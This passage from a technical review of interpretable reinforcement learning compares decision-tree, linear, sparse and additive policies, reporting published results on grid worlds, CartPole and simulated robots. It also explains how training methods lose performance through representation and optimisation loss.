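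Some researchers defend tree policies with a proof that trees are universal approximators, meaning that a large enough tree can approximate any reasonably well-behaved function as closely as desired. Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, make this claim for their trees, called ICCTs, which have a linear formula at each leaf. They conclude that these trees can learn control policies in any domain, "assuming that the ICCT has a reasonable depth".

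A tree can approximate any policy by cutting the state space into boxes so small that the desired action hardly changes within a box, and giving each box its own leaf. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of features. MountainCar has two features, so ten intervals per feature give 100 leaves, which fit in a tree of depth 7. A task with eight features would need 100 million leaves and a depth of 27. Linear formulas at the leaves allow larger boxes, but in the worst case the growth is still exponential.

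The representation loss goes to zero when trees can be any size, but most of those trees are unreadable. Universal approximation gives no guarantee for trees with at most 16 leaves. Neural networks are universal approximators too, so this is no reason to prefer a tree.

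## Tests on tasks where the best small tree is known

On some tasks a limit on size does not lower a tree's return, but on others the tree loses most of its return. If a task is small and its transition probabilities and rewards are known, a computer can find the best tree of a given size. That tree's return gives the exact representation loss, and comparing a trained tree's return with it gives the optimisation loss.

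### The best tree at each depth

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, searched for the best trees on 13 tasks with between 16 and 2,424 states. Their method describes the tree with yes-or-no variables, which record the feature and threshold at each node and the action at each leaf. Further variables $x_{s,a}$ give the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The method maximises the return,

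$$\sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\,R(s,a),$$

subject to

$$\sum_a x_{s,a} = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} p(s \mid s',a)\,x_{s',a} \quad\text{for every state } s,$$

where $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. The constraint makes the agent leave each state as often as it starts or arrives there. Another constraint sets $x_{s,a}$ to zero unless the tree takes action $a$ in state $s$. A standard solver then looks for better and better trees while lowering an upper limit on what any tree of that size could earn. When the best tree so far comes within 0.01% of the limit, Vos and Verwer count it as optimal.

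The table gives the representation loss on a scale where a uniformly random policy scores 0 and the best policy of any kind scores 1. The sign ≤ marks cases where the solver had no proof after two hours, so the loss may be smaller than the number shown. (In five of those cases the number comes from a tree that imitates the optimal policy, because it beat the solver's tree.)

| Task | States | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
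|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 101 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blackjack | 533 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | 200 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic lights | 361 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 3D navigation | 125 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen lake, 4×4 | 16 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Frozen lake, 8×8 | 64 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Frozen lake, 12×12 | 144 | 0.94 | 0.66 | ≤ 0.32 | ≤ 0.19 |
| Computer network 1 | 256 | 0.16 | 0.11 | ≤ 0.08 | ≤ 0.08 |
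| Computer network 2 | 256 | 0.73 | ≤ 0.45 | ≤ 0.41 | ≤ 0.28 |
| Computer network, tree | 128 | 1.03 | 0.63 | ≤ 0.29 | ≤ 0.14 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 2,424 | 1.06 | ≤ 0.39 | ≤ 0.20 | ≤ 0.17 |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | 1.36 | ≤ 0.81 | ≤ 0.50 | ≤ 0.36 |

A loss above 1 means the best tree does worse than a random policy. This can happen because a tree of depth 1 has two leaves and so can use only two actions, while a random policy uses all of them.

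The performance loss can disappear abruptly as the tree gets deeper. In the 3D navigation task, a robot crosses a 5×5×5 world in which each cell has its own chance of destroying it. A tree of depth 2 is hardly better than random, but a tree of depth 3 matches the best policy of any kind with seven tests. A tree that copied an optimal policy cell by cell needed 68 tests.

Vos and Verwer's conclusion that there is no trade-off between performance and interpretability in small environments is stronger than their results support. Trees of depth 3 came close to the optimum on eight of the 13 tasks. On two of the other five, the solver proved that even the best trees of depth 2 lose 0.66 and 0.63. All seven proven losses at depth 3 are 0.05 or less, but these tasks are probably easier, because the solver can finish its proof sooner when a tree's return is close to the unrestricted optimum.

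The method needs the complete transition and reward functions, so it doesn't learn by trial and error. It also slows down quickly as tasks grow. The 4×4 frozen lake took two seconds at depth 3, and the inventory task took 42 minutes. *SPOT* (2025) instead searches by combining policy iteration with branch-and-bound, to reduce the running time. Vos and Verwer also trained soft trees with policy gradients and then hardened them. Although a good small tree often existed for these tasks, the hardened trees did no better than a random policy, so Vos and Verwer left them out of the comparison.

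### Asking about a feature as an action

Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, showed how to train a decision tree with ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms. They add actions that let the agent ask about one feature, such as "is $x \le 1$?". The agent chooses its next action using only the answers since its last real move, so a sequence of questions followed by a move is a path through a decision tree.

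Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, illustrate this with a grid of four cells. The coordinates $x$ and $y$ run from 0 to 2, so the centre of the upper-left cell is (0.5, 1.5). The goal is the lower-right cell, and the agent earns 1 for each move it makes from there and 0 for any other move. One optimal policy is a tree with a single test: if $x \le 1$, go right; otherwise, go down.

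An iterative bounding MDP keeps a lower and an upper bound for each feature alongside its true value. Before any question, the bounds cover the whole grid. A question narrows the bounds, leaves the agent where it is and earns a fixed reward $\zeta$. A move changes the position, earns the normal reward and resets the bounds. This is what happens when the agent follows the one-test tree from the upper-left cell:

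| Step | True position | Bounds on $x$ | Bounds on $y$ | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 1.5) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Ask "$x \le 1$?" | $\zeta$ |
| 1 | (0.5, 1.5) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | Go right | 0 |
| 2 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Ask "$x \le 1$?" | $\zeta$ |
| 3 | (1.5, 1.5) | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Go down | 0 |
| 4 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Ask "$x \le 1$?" | $\zeta$ |
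| 5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | Go down | 1 |

To read off the tree, one starts with the widest bounds and looks up the policy's action. Here the action is a question, which becomes the root. Each answer gives a new set of bounds, and the actions for these two sets become the root's children. The action is "go right" for $x$ between 0 and 1 and "go down" for $x$ between 1 and 2, so both children are leaves. If either action were another question, it would become a new node and the procedure would continue below it.

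The resulting tree takes the same actions as the trained policy, so converting the policy to a tree loses no performance. This holds even if a neural network computes the policy during training, because the tree lists the network's output for every set of bounds that can occur. Topin and colleagues adapted PPO in this way, giving the actor only the bounds and the critic both the bounds and the true features.

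The reward $\zeta$ controls the size of the tree. Topin and colleagues usually made it a small penalty, such as −0.01, so that the agent asks a question only when the answer is worth more than the penalty. They did not have to choose the shape of the tree in advance.

### Why the bounds make the task harder

The policy must ignore the true position, because otherwise it would not need any tests and could not be read as a tree. It must also be deterministic, since each node needs a single test or action.

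Kohler and colleagues show that training such a policy means finding the best deterministic memoryless policy in a partially observable MDP, a problem that researchers have studied for decades. In such an MDP, the agent's observation may leave out part of the state. Here the agent observes the bounds but not the position. A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone, so every decision tree corresponds to a deterministic memoryless policy. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023) had already described the task this way, but Kohler and colleagues used the link to explain why training fails.

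Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard, even when the transitions and rewards are known. This result describes how the work grows with the size of the problem in the worst case, so it explains little about a problem as small as the grid. The grid has nine possible sets of bounds and six actions (four moves and two questions), which gives $6^9$, or about ten million, policies, and a computer could check them all.

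Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan showed in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that the best memoryless policy may have to choose actions at random. In their example, two states look the same to the agent. Action A earns 1 in the first state and moves the agent to the second, where A earns −1 and leaves the agent in place. Action B does the same with the states swapped. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that could tell the states apart would alternate between the actions and earn 1 at every step, for a return of 10. An agent that can't tell them apart and always takes the same action earns at best 1 once and −1 at every later step, for a return of −8. Choosing A or B with equal probability gives an expected return of 0, which is better than always taking A or always taking B.

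The same thing happens on the grid. A policy that checks no features and goes right or down with equal probability soon reaches the goal and then earns 1 at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and all four starting cells equally likely, its return is about 98. Its two actions are tied, so keeping only the more likely one, as in the corridor with swapped controls, would leave either "always go right" or "always go down". Each has a return of 49.75, because an agent that starts in the wrong row or column never reaches the goal. A policy gradient searches among random policies, so it can find one with a high return that becomes a bad tree when made deterministic.

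Singh and colleagues also showed that there may be no memoryless policy that is best for every observation. This is a problem for Q-learning, which keeps a table of each action's estimated return and chooses the action with the highest estimate. When the agent sees only the bounds, each estimate is an average over the positions it might be in. Changing the action for one observation changes how often the agent is in each position, which changes the estimates for other observations. On the grid, "always go down" is better than the one-test tree for an agent that starts in the upper-right cell, because the agent skips the test and saves time, but it is much worse overall.

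Learning can still succeed. Loch and Singh (1998), in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, used Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, with a technique that credits each reward to several recent actions. In a maze with 30 observations, the learned policy took a total of 416 steps to reach the goal from each of the 46 starting squares, compared with 404 for an agent that knows its position. An exhaustive method had already shown that 416 was the best possible total for a memoryless policy. Loch and Singh found the best or a very good policy on all four of their test problems.

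### Results on the four-cell grid

Kohler and colleagues tested Q-learning, Sarsa and a basic policy gradient, plus an "asymmetric" version of each. In the asymmetric versions, the learner uses the true position during training, but the final policy receives only the bounds. They trained every algorithm with 100 values of $\zeta$ between 0 and 1, and repeated each run 100 times.

These values of $\zeta$ are positive, so the agent receives a reward for asking. The reason is that a question takes up a time step. At the goal, the one-test tree asks before every move and therefore earns 1 only every other step. Without a reward for asking, its return would be 48.8, slightly less than the 49.75 for always going right. Topin and colleagues reduce this problem by using a separate discount factor close to 1 for questions, whereas Kohler and colleagues discount questions and moves alike. At $\zeta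 = 0.5$, Kohler and colleagues' formulas give the following returns:

| Policy | Return with questions |
|---|---|
| One test, then right or down | 73.9 |
| One test, then a second test on one side | 73.6 |
| Always right (or always down) | 49.75 |

The one-test tree is best for almost the whole range, but most runs ended with a tree that has no tests and always takes the same action. At $\zeta = 0.5$, Q-learning produced such a tree in nearly all of its 100 runs. The asymmetric versions of Q-learning and Sarsa found the one-test tree more often than the ordinary versions, but none of the six algorithms found it reliably. On the original grid, where questions take no time, the one-test tree earns 99.0 and always going right earns 49.75. The optimisation loss is therefore about half the possible return, even though the representation loss is zero.

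The algorithms did consistently find the best policy when Kohler and colleagues set $\zeta$ below 0 or above 1, but for those values the best policy is trivial because it either never gathers information or does nothing else.

A second experiment fixed $\zeta$ at 0.5 and varied the training settings, such as the learning rate and the amount of exploration, with ten runs of a million steps for each combination. Averaged over all settings, Q-learning found the one-test tree about 3% of the time. The same algorithm found the best policy about 50% of the time when it could use the agent's true position. The grid is equally small in both cases, so task size cannot explain the difference.

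The 3% includes many poor settings. With the best settings, asymmetric Q-learning and asymmetric Sarsa each found the one-test tree in all ten runs, while the policy gradient found it in four out of ten. The problem is therefore solvable, but finding good settings took a lot of practice. Asymmetric Q-learning alone had 768 combinations to test, which took 7.7 billion steps on a grid with four cells.

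### When nothing depends on the agent's moves

Kohler and colleagues turned the grid into a classification task to test whether hidden information was the cause. The four cells became four data points, each with one of two labels. The agent may ask about $x$ or $y$ and then has to name the label. The next data point is drawn at random, regardless of the agent's answer.

The bounds now contain all the information the agent can use. If it has learned that $x \le 1$, two of the four points remain and each is equally likely. This holds whatever the agent did earlier, because its answers don't affect which point comes next. The observation can therefore serve as the state of an ordinary MDP, and some deterministic policy is optimal. Q-learning, Sarsa and the policy gradient all found the best tree consistently. *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box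 Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same construction to build classification trees.

This supports Kohler and colleagues' explanation, though the classification task is also easier because the agent doesn't have to plan ahead. The runs in which the agent knew its position are further support, because they required planning and still succeeded far more often than the runs with hidden positions. It is unclear how much of the failure comes from discounting questions in the same way as moves. With this discounting, the random policy is worth 98 and the best tree only 73.9 at $\zeta = 0.5$, which strongly pushes the policy gradient away from asking questions. A separate discount factor for questions would bring the two values much closer.

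### CartPole and the limits of the test

Topin and colleagues had reported much better results. On CartPole, a standard task where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps, their version of PPO produced trees of depth at most 2 with an average return of 199.3. When Kohler and colleagues reran this experiment, their best PPO setting averaged 139, and no setting with the original $\zeta$ of −0.01 averaged more than 119. Some runs produced good trees, with returns of about 175, but the most common trees repeated one action forever, either the same push or the same question. Topin and colleagues describe a depth limit that removes the option of asking after a set number of questions, whereas Kohler and colleagues ended the episode or gave a negative reward when the agent asked too many. This difference may have affected the results.

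The pattern was similar on another of Topin and colleagues' own tasks, in which a car drives 50 units along a three-lane road. One lane is safe but gives 10% less reward, and the other two have potholes that each subtract 5 points. Staying in the safe lane throughout earns 45 points, and the best possible return is about 50. PPO averaged 45.4 with trees about one level deep, so it had learned little more than to stay in the safe lane. A version of Q-learning reached 49.2 on the same task.

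All of this evidence concerns one way of training trees, in which the agent decides step by step whether to ask another question. Kohler and colleagues recommend replacing it with imitation or with trees whose shape is fixed in advance, but they did not test fixed-shape trees on the grid. Policy-gradient methods for such trees adjust the questions directly, and the agent makes a real move at every step, so it cannot get stuck asking questions and loses no time to them. Some information is still hidden, because all the states in a leaf share the same action probabilities. That was enough to trap the policy gradient in Bhandari and Russo's two-state task.

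## Training experiments with linear policies

A linear policy has no thresholds, so policy gradients can train it exactly as they train a neural network. It needs no conversion into a readable form afterwards.

Most experiments with linear policies use simulated robots, whose actions are motor torques. The policy computes a weighted sum of the features for each motor and adds random noise during training:

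$$a \sim \mathcal{N}(w \cdot s + b,\ \sigma^2), \qquad \nabla_w \log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{a - w\cdot s - b}{\sigma^2}\, s.$$

Suppose a motor's two features are 0.5 and −2, its mean torque is 0.1, $\sigma$ is 0.2, and the agent draws a torque of 0.3. The gradient is $5 \times (0.5, -2) = (2.5, -10)$. If the extra torque turned out well, the update raises the first weight and lowers the second. Both changes increase the mean torque in similar states.

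### Six simulated robots

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, trained such policies on six standard tasks, in which robots ranging from a swimmer to a humanoid learn to move forward. They used the natural policy gradient, with the update

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \sqrt{\frac{\delta}{g^\top F^{-1} g}}\; F^{-1} g.$$

Here $g$ is the ordinary policy gradient. The matrix $F$, the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi\, (\nabla_\theta \log \pi)^\top$, measures how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. The constant $\delta$ sets the step size, and a value of 0.05 worked for every task.

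With a single weight and a single feature, the rule moves the weight by $\sigma\sqrt{\delta / \mathbb{E}[s^2]}$ in the direction of the gradient. For $\sigma = 1$, the step is 0.22 for a feature of typical size 1 and 0.0022 for a feature of typical size 100. The step adapts to the units of each feature, which helps when joint angles and velocities go straight into a weighted sum. Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change the step. Rajeswaran and colleagues first tried the plain gradient, which was very sensitive to the step size.

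They also trained a "random-feature" policy, which takes the sine of several hundred fixed random mixtures of all the inputs and learns linear weights on the results. For comparison, they used scores from neural networks trained with TRPO, a close relative of the natural gradient. These scores came from the website of OpenAI Gym, the collection that contains these tasks.

| Task | Linear | Random features | Network |
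|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| Cheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

With the training noise removed, the linear policy scored below the network on five of the six tasks, but never by more than 14%. Removing the noise raised the linear policy's score on all six tasks (on Humanoid from 5,873 to 6,440), so the comparison may favor the linear policies if the published network scores include noise. With the noise left in, the linear policy scored 3,810 on Cheetah, 21% less than the network.

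Rajeswaran and colleagues reported that linear policies cut computing time by a factor of almost 20, because they have far fewer parameters than networks. Which policy needed less experience depended on the task. On Walker, the linear policy took 36,840 episodes to reach a score of 4,390 and the network took 14,250, but on Ant the linear policy needed fewer episodes than the network.

### Starting the walker on the ground

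In the standard tasks, every episode starts with the robot in nearly the same position, and for most robots it ends if they fall, so the policy only has to work in the narrow range of states around one gait. Over a narrow enough range, a linear function approximates almost any smooth function, which probably helps to explain the scores above. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that the trained walker fell over after a small push and could not get up, and that the swimmer could not turn if something changed its heading.

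They therefore built harder versions of four tasks. Some walker episodes began with the robot lying on the ground, a fall no longer ended an episode, and the reward included a term for keeping the torso at the right height. They also changed masses and motor strengths to make the robots less powerful for their weight.

On the harder walker task, a policy with 500 random features did best, followed by the neural network. The linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but it walked less efficiently than the others. Getting up and walking may need different responses to the same joint angle, and one weighted sum has to serve for both. (Trees with a separate linear rule in each leaf are one way around this.)

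Rajeswaran and colleagues concluded that simple policies were sufficient on the harder tasks too. That is true of the random-feature policy, but nobody could interpret it, since every feature mixes all the inputs at random. The linear policy was the only interpretable one in the comparison, and it performed worse. They also wrote that the existing benchmarks were insufficient to determine which kind of policy suits control best.

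### Linear policies found by random search

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, trained linear policies on the same six tasks without a policy gradient. Their method changes all the weights $M$ by a small random amount $\nu\delta_k$, runs an episode, then runs another with the opposite change. After trying several such pairs, it keeps the $b$ most promising and updates

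$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\big[r(M+\nu\delta_k) - r(M-\nu\delta_k)\big]\,\delta_k,$$

where $r$ is the return of an episode, $\alpha$ is a step size and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the returns used. If a change earns 900 and its opposite earns 700, the weights move towards the change. The policy itself contains no randomness, and the method never needs the derivative of an action probability.

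The best linear policies scored 11,600 on Humanoid and 11,389 on Walker, about twice the 2017 scores. Both studies searched the same class of policies, so the 2017 natural-gradient policies had an optimisation loss of at least 5,160 points on Humanoid and 6,155 on Walker. This loss was not apparent in 2017 because the linear policies scored close to the networks, which were presumably also far from the best possible return.

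Part of the difference comes from the reward. The Humanoid task gives 5 points for every step in which the robot has not fallen, so standing still for 1,000 steps scores nearly 5,000. The linear policy and the 2017 network each scored only about 1,450 points more than that. Random search tended to get stuck on policies that stand still, so Mania and colleagues removed this bonus during training and restored it for the final scores. The same change could be made when training with a policy-gradient method.

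The high scores are also the best results across all the training settings and three random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices). When Mania and colleagues repeated the training with 100 seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on five tasks but only 20% of the time on Walker. Some humanoids learned to hop on one leg or walk backwards. The results show that good linear policies exist for these robots, but a single training run often fails to find them.

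Mania and colleagues also tried a small, three-feature control problem whose optimal policy is known to be linear, so there is no representation loss. Random search found nearly optimal policies, but it needed orders of magnitude more data than a method that first estimated how the system moves. They expected, but did not test, that this problem would be particularly hard for policy gradients, because judging a policy takes long episodes and the noise in the gradient grows with episode length.

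### Network scores since then

Networks have improved a lot on some of these tasks. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* compares five ways of training them, with ten runs of a million steps for each. The table shows the highest network average on each task next to the best linear score from random search.

| Task | Best linear policy, 2018 | Best network average, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
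| Hopper | 3,909 | 3,511 |
| Cheetah | 6,722 | 17,433 |
| Walker | 11,389 | 6,096 |
| Ant | 5,146 | 8,509 |
| Humanoid | 11,600 | 10,223 |

The columns are only roughly comparable. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses newer simulation software, and its averages include unlucky runs, whereas the linear scores are maxima. The networks also trained on much less experience. A million steps is 1,000 full-length Humanoid episodes, while both the natural gradient and random search needed well over 100,000 episodes (many of them cut short by a fall) to bring a linear policy to a score of 6,000. The networks' faster learning seems to come from the newer training methods, since a network trained with PPO scored only 477 on Humanoid after the same million steps.

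The results on Cheetah are the best evidence that linear policies have a representation loss. By 2018 a network had reached about 11,500 on the older version of the task. Random search also depended less on the seed on Cheetah than on any other task, so bad luck probably doesn't explain the linear policies' lower scores. But nobody has proved how high a linear policy can score on Cheetah, and a better training method might still find a better one.

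On Walker and Humanoid, the old linear scores are still higher than the network averages. These tasks are difficult for networks at this budget: *SAVGO* (2026), which introduces another method for training networks, reports its largest gains on the same two robots. The robot results show that a textbook, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), is too sweeping when it calls linear policies "mainly of educational interest" because they cannot express complex behaviour. The harder walker task and Cheetah do give this view some support.

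### Is a linear policy for Humanoid readable?

The number of weights in a linear policy is the number of features times the number of motors. *Multi-Actor Multi-Critic Deep Deterministic Reinforcement Learning with a Novel Q-Ensemble Method* (2025) lists 11 features and 3 motors for Hopper, so a linear policy has 33 weights plus three constants, few enough to print on an index card. In 2017, this policy scored within 1% of the network.

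The current version of Humanoid has 348 features and 17 motors, so a linear policy for it has 5,916 weights and 17 constants. That is more than the 4,547 parameters in the MountainCar network used earlier as an example of an unreadable policy. A Humanoid network with two hidden layers of 64 units would have 27,601 parameters, only about five times as many as the linear policy.

The linear Humanoid policy fails Lipton's test of simulatability. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need about an hour to calculate one motor's torque and 16 hours to calculate a single action. For comparison, *ReShap* (2026) presents linear rules with 12 and 14 terms as interpretable descriptions of networks that play Ms. Pac-Man. The rule for one Humanoid motor is about 25 times as long.

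The individual weights are hard to interpret too. If two joint angles always rise and fall together while the robot walks, weights of 5 and −4 produce the same torque as weights of 1 and 0, so a large weight does not show that a feature matters. Even someone who understood every torque would have to work out the physics to know how the robot will move.

An engineer can check specific properties of a large linear policy without understanding the whole policy. For example, if a velocity sensor reads 0.1 too high, the torque is off by 0.1 times the policy's weight on that sensor, in every state. In a neural network, the size of the error would depend on all the other features.

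### Sparse policies

A policy with thousands of weights becomes readable if training sets nearly all of them to zero. *Parametric PDE Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Differentiable L0-Sparse Polynomial Policies* (2024) uses this approach to control the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of flame fronts and thin films that behaves chaotically without control. The agent has to keep the system at zero with little control effort, using eight sensors and eight actuators spaced along a line. It also observes a physical parameter $\mu$.

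Each actuator's policy is a weighted sum of products of up to three of the nine inputs. That gives 220 terms per actuator and 1,760 in all. The training method is TD3, an actor-critic algorithm whose critic estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ of each action. The actor follows the slope of $Q$ towards better actions, minus a penalty for every coefficient it keeps. A plain count of coefficients has no useful gradient, so the method uses a smooth substitute with a trainable on-off mask. One of the resulting rules is

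$$a_4 = \tanh(-7.524\,m_4 + 0.226\,m_3^2 - 2.128\,m_3m_7 - 2.659\,m_8\mu - 0.691\,m_1\mu^2 - 0.317\,\mu^3),$$

where $m_i$ is the reading of sensor $i$ and $\tanh$ keeps the action between −1 and 1. If sensor 4 reads 0.1 and everything else is zero, the actuator pushes with −0.64. So it mostly pushes back against the disturbance at its own position. Six of the 220 terms remain, few enough for a person to work out by hand.

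Pruning takes place during training, whereas *SINDy-RL* (2024) trains a network first and then fits a sparse formula to it.

In *HypEMBER*, Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues (2026) compared the sparse policy with four neural methods. Their second task was to steer a particle through a swirling flow. The table shows the mean training reward over five seeds, with standard deviations.

| Policy | Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | Swirling flow |
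|---|---|---|
| Sparse polynomial, TD3 | −186.4 ± 66.8 | −69.0 ± 2.2 |
| Network, TD3 | −207.9 ± 48.5 | −76.5 ± 5.5 |
| SUNRISE (several networks) | −143.0 ± 77.9 | −49.3 ± 7.4 |
| HypeRL (a network that sets another's weights) | −70.4 ± 6.2 | −34.2 ± 1.3 |
| HypEMBER (both ideas combined) | −82.9 ± 8.4 | −28.6 ± 5.5 |

The comparison with the TD3 network is the fairest test of the policy class because both policies were trained with the same algorithm. The sparse policy did better on both tasks, though on the first task the difference was small compared with the spread between seeds. The three other neural methods did much better than either, but they also changed the critic and other parts of training, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the gap is representation loss.

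Botteghi and colleagues found that the coefficients attached to the physical parameter were close to zero, which helped to explain the policy's limited performance. The policy barely used the parameter, which also made it insensitive to errors in the parameter's value.

The approach has to start from a short list of inputs, because products of up to three of Humanoid's 348 features would give more than seven million candidate terms for each motor.

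### Additive policies

An additive policy replaces each weight in a linear policy with a curve, so a motor's torque or an action's score is $b + f_1(s_1) + \dots + f_n(s_n)$. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) proposed using a small neural network for each curve in *Neural Additive Models*. A person can't read these networks but can plot them, because each has only one input. The curves are smooth, so policy gradients can train them directly.

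*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Neural Additive Models for Inventory Management* (2023) used PPO to train a neural additive policy to place orders in a supply chain with several stages. The policy performed about as well as an ordinary network in the one simulated environment tested. Unlike a linear rule, an additive policy can react strongly to medium stock levels and weakly to extreme ones. But the effect of one feature still can't depend on the value of another, so its representation loss on the XOR task would be 0.25, the same as for a linear rule.

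### Spectral methods and the number of features

Yi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Interpretability and Performance in Reinforcement Learning*, changed how the weights are estimated. Their method is a form of Q-learning, so it uses no policy gradient. It learns from a fixed set of past records, without the agent interacting with the environment, and fits a separate linear estimate of the return for each time step.

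Ordinary least squares divides by the variance of the data in each direction of the feature space. In a direction with a variance of only 0.01, this multiplies any noise by 100. One version of the spectral method drops all directions whose variance is below a cut-off, while other versions gradually reduce the influence of low-variance directions. The adaptive part of the method sets the cut-off from the data.

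On records from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, the policy's reward was 0.599 with all 34 features and 0.649 with only the five most influential. On advertising data from the shopping site Taobao, it was 0.02 with all 14 features and 0.045 with the top three. Dropping features cannot reduce the representation loss, so the improvement must come from better estimates of the remaining weights. Picking the best number of features after seeing the rewards probably accounts for some of it.

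Neural networks and kernel methods, which are both flexible but hard to interpret, still earned more on the Kuaishou data, though they took much longer to train. In a simulation where Yi and colleagues generated the data from a linear model, a neural network had the smallest prediction error, with two of the spectral methods close behind. A linear model could fit that data perfectly, so the remaining gap came from errors in estimating the weights.

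## Training experiments with softened decision trees

A linear policy must use the same weighted sum in every state, whereas a decision tree can apply one rule when the car rolls left and another when it rolls right. Training the tree is difficult because a policy gradient gives almost no signal about where a hard tree's thresholds should be. Most work in this area therefore trains a soft tree and hardens it during or after training.

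### The gradient of a soft tree

Each node of a soft tree computes

$$y = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(w \cdot s - b)\big),$$

where $s$ is the list of features, $w$ and $b$ are trainable, and $\alpha$ sets how steep the sigmoid is. The node sends a share $y$ of the state down its "true" branch and $1-y$ down the other. The weight $P_\ell(s)$ of a leaf is the product of the shares along its path, and the policy averages the leaves:

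$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_\ell P_\ell(s)\,\pi_\ell(a).$$

Here is a made-up tree for MountainCar with two nodes, $\alpha = 1$ and only two actions, left and right:

- Node 1 computes $y_1 = \sigma(2x + 100v + 1)$. Its true branch ends in leaf A, which pushes right with probability 0.9. Its false branch leads to node 2.
- Node 2 computes $y_2 = \sigma(8x + 50v + 6)$. Its true branch ends in leaf B, which pushes right with probability 0.1, and its false branch in leaf C, which pushes right with probability 0.8.

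At $x = -0.5$ and $v = -0.009$ the two sums are −0.9 and 1.55, so $y_1 = 0.29$ and $y_2 = 0.82$. Leaves A, B and C get weights of 0.29, 0.59 and 0.12, and the probability of pushing right is

$$0.29 \times 0.9 + 0.59 \times 0.1 + 0.12 \times 0.8 = 0.42.$$

Raising the constant in node 1 from 1 to 1.1 increases this probability to 0.43. In a hard tree, the same change would usually have no effect on a recorded step. The probability has a derivative with respect to every weight and constant in the soft tree, so PPO can train the tree as it would a network.

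### Turning the soft tree into a hard one

The usual conversion keeps only the largest weight in each node, replaces the sigmoid with a step, and assigns each leaf its most likely action. Node 1 becomes $100v + 1 > 0$, or $v > -0.01$. The car's velocity of −0.009 passes this test, so the hard tree pushes right, although the soft tree gave left the higher probability. The actions differ because the conversion kept the constant of 1 but dropped the position term, which is −1 at $x = -0.5$ and cancelled the constant in the soft tree.

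Node 2 becomes $v > -0.12$. This is always true because MountainCar limits the speed to 0.07, so the hard tree can never reach leaf C.

The result also depends on the units. If the velocity were recorded in hundredths, node 1 would be $2x + v' + 1$, and the conversion would keep the position instead of the velocity. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) still uses the largest-weight rule.

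*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) keeps all the weights and replaces only the sigmoids with step functions, which gives an oblique tree. In the example, both the soft tree and the oblique tree push left, but replacing the sigmoids can change the action even with the same weights. At $v = -0.001$, the soft tree pushes right with probability 0.53, while the oblique tree takes the false branch at node 1 and pushes left.

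The bridge study reduces this problem by using sigmoids that are already steep, with $\alpha$ around 100. This weakens the gradient for most states, leaving it strong only for those very close to the threshold. At $v = -0.001$, for example, the derivative of $y_1$ with respect to the constant in node 1 falls from 0.25 to 0.005.

### Returns before and after conversion

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) first compared policy gradients with Q-learning on a chain of four states. The agent earns a reward of 1 in each of the two middle states, and the episode ends if it reaches either end. The best policy is a tree with one test, which sends the agent right if the state's number is below 2.5 and left otherwise. Silva and colleagues set the leaves to suitable values and calculated how each method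 would move the threshold from every starting point.

The Q-learning update was zero at five thresholds, only one of which was the best. The policy-gradient update was zero at a single threshold, about 2.465 or 2.535 depending on which middle state the episode started in. Q-learning adjusts the threshold to make the leaves' predictions of return more accurate, which need not improve the policy. This comparison is a reasonable argument for policy gradients, but it covers only one parameter in one tiny task. In Bhandari and Russo's two-state task, a policy gradient with one parameter gets stuck.

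Silva and colleagues then trained soft trees with PPO on four tasks. Two are standard benchmarks, CartPole and Lunar Lander; in the latter, a spacecraft has to land on a pad. In the third, two drones track spreading wildfires. The fourth is a small battle in the video game StarCraft II, where the policy's input is a hand-made list of 37 features instead of the screen image. They also trained rule lists, which are trees in which the "true" branch of every test leads directly to a leaf.

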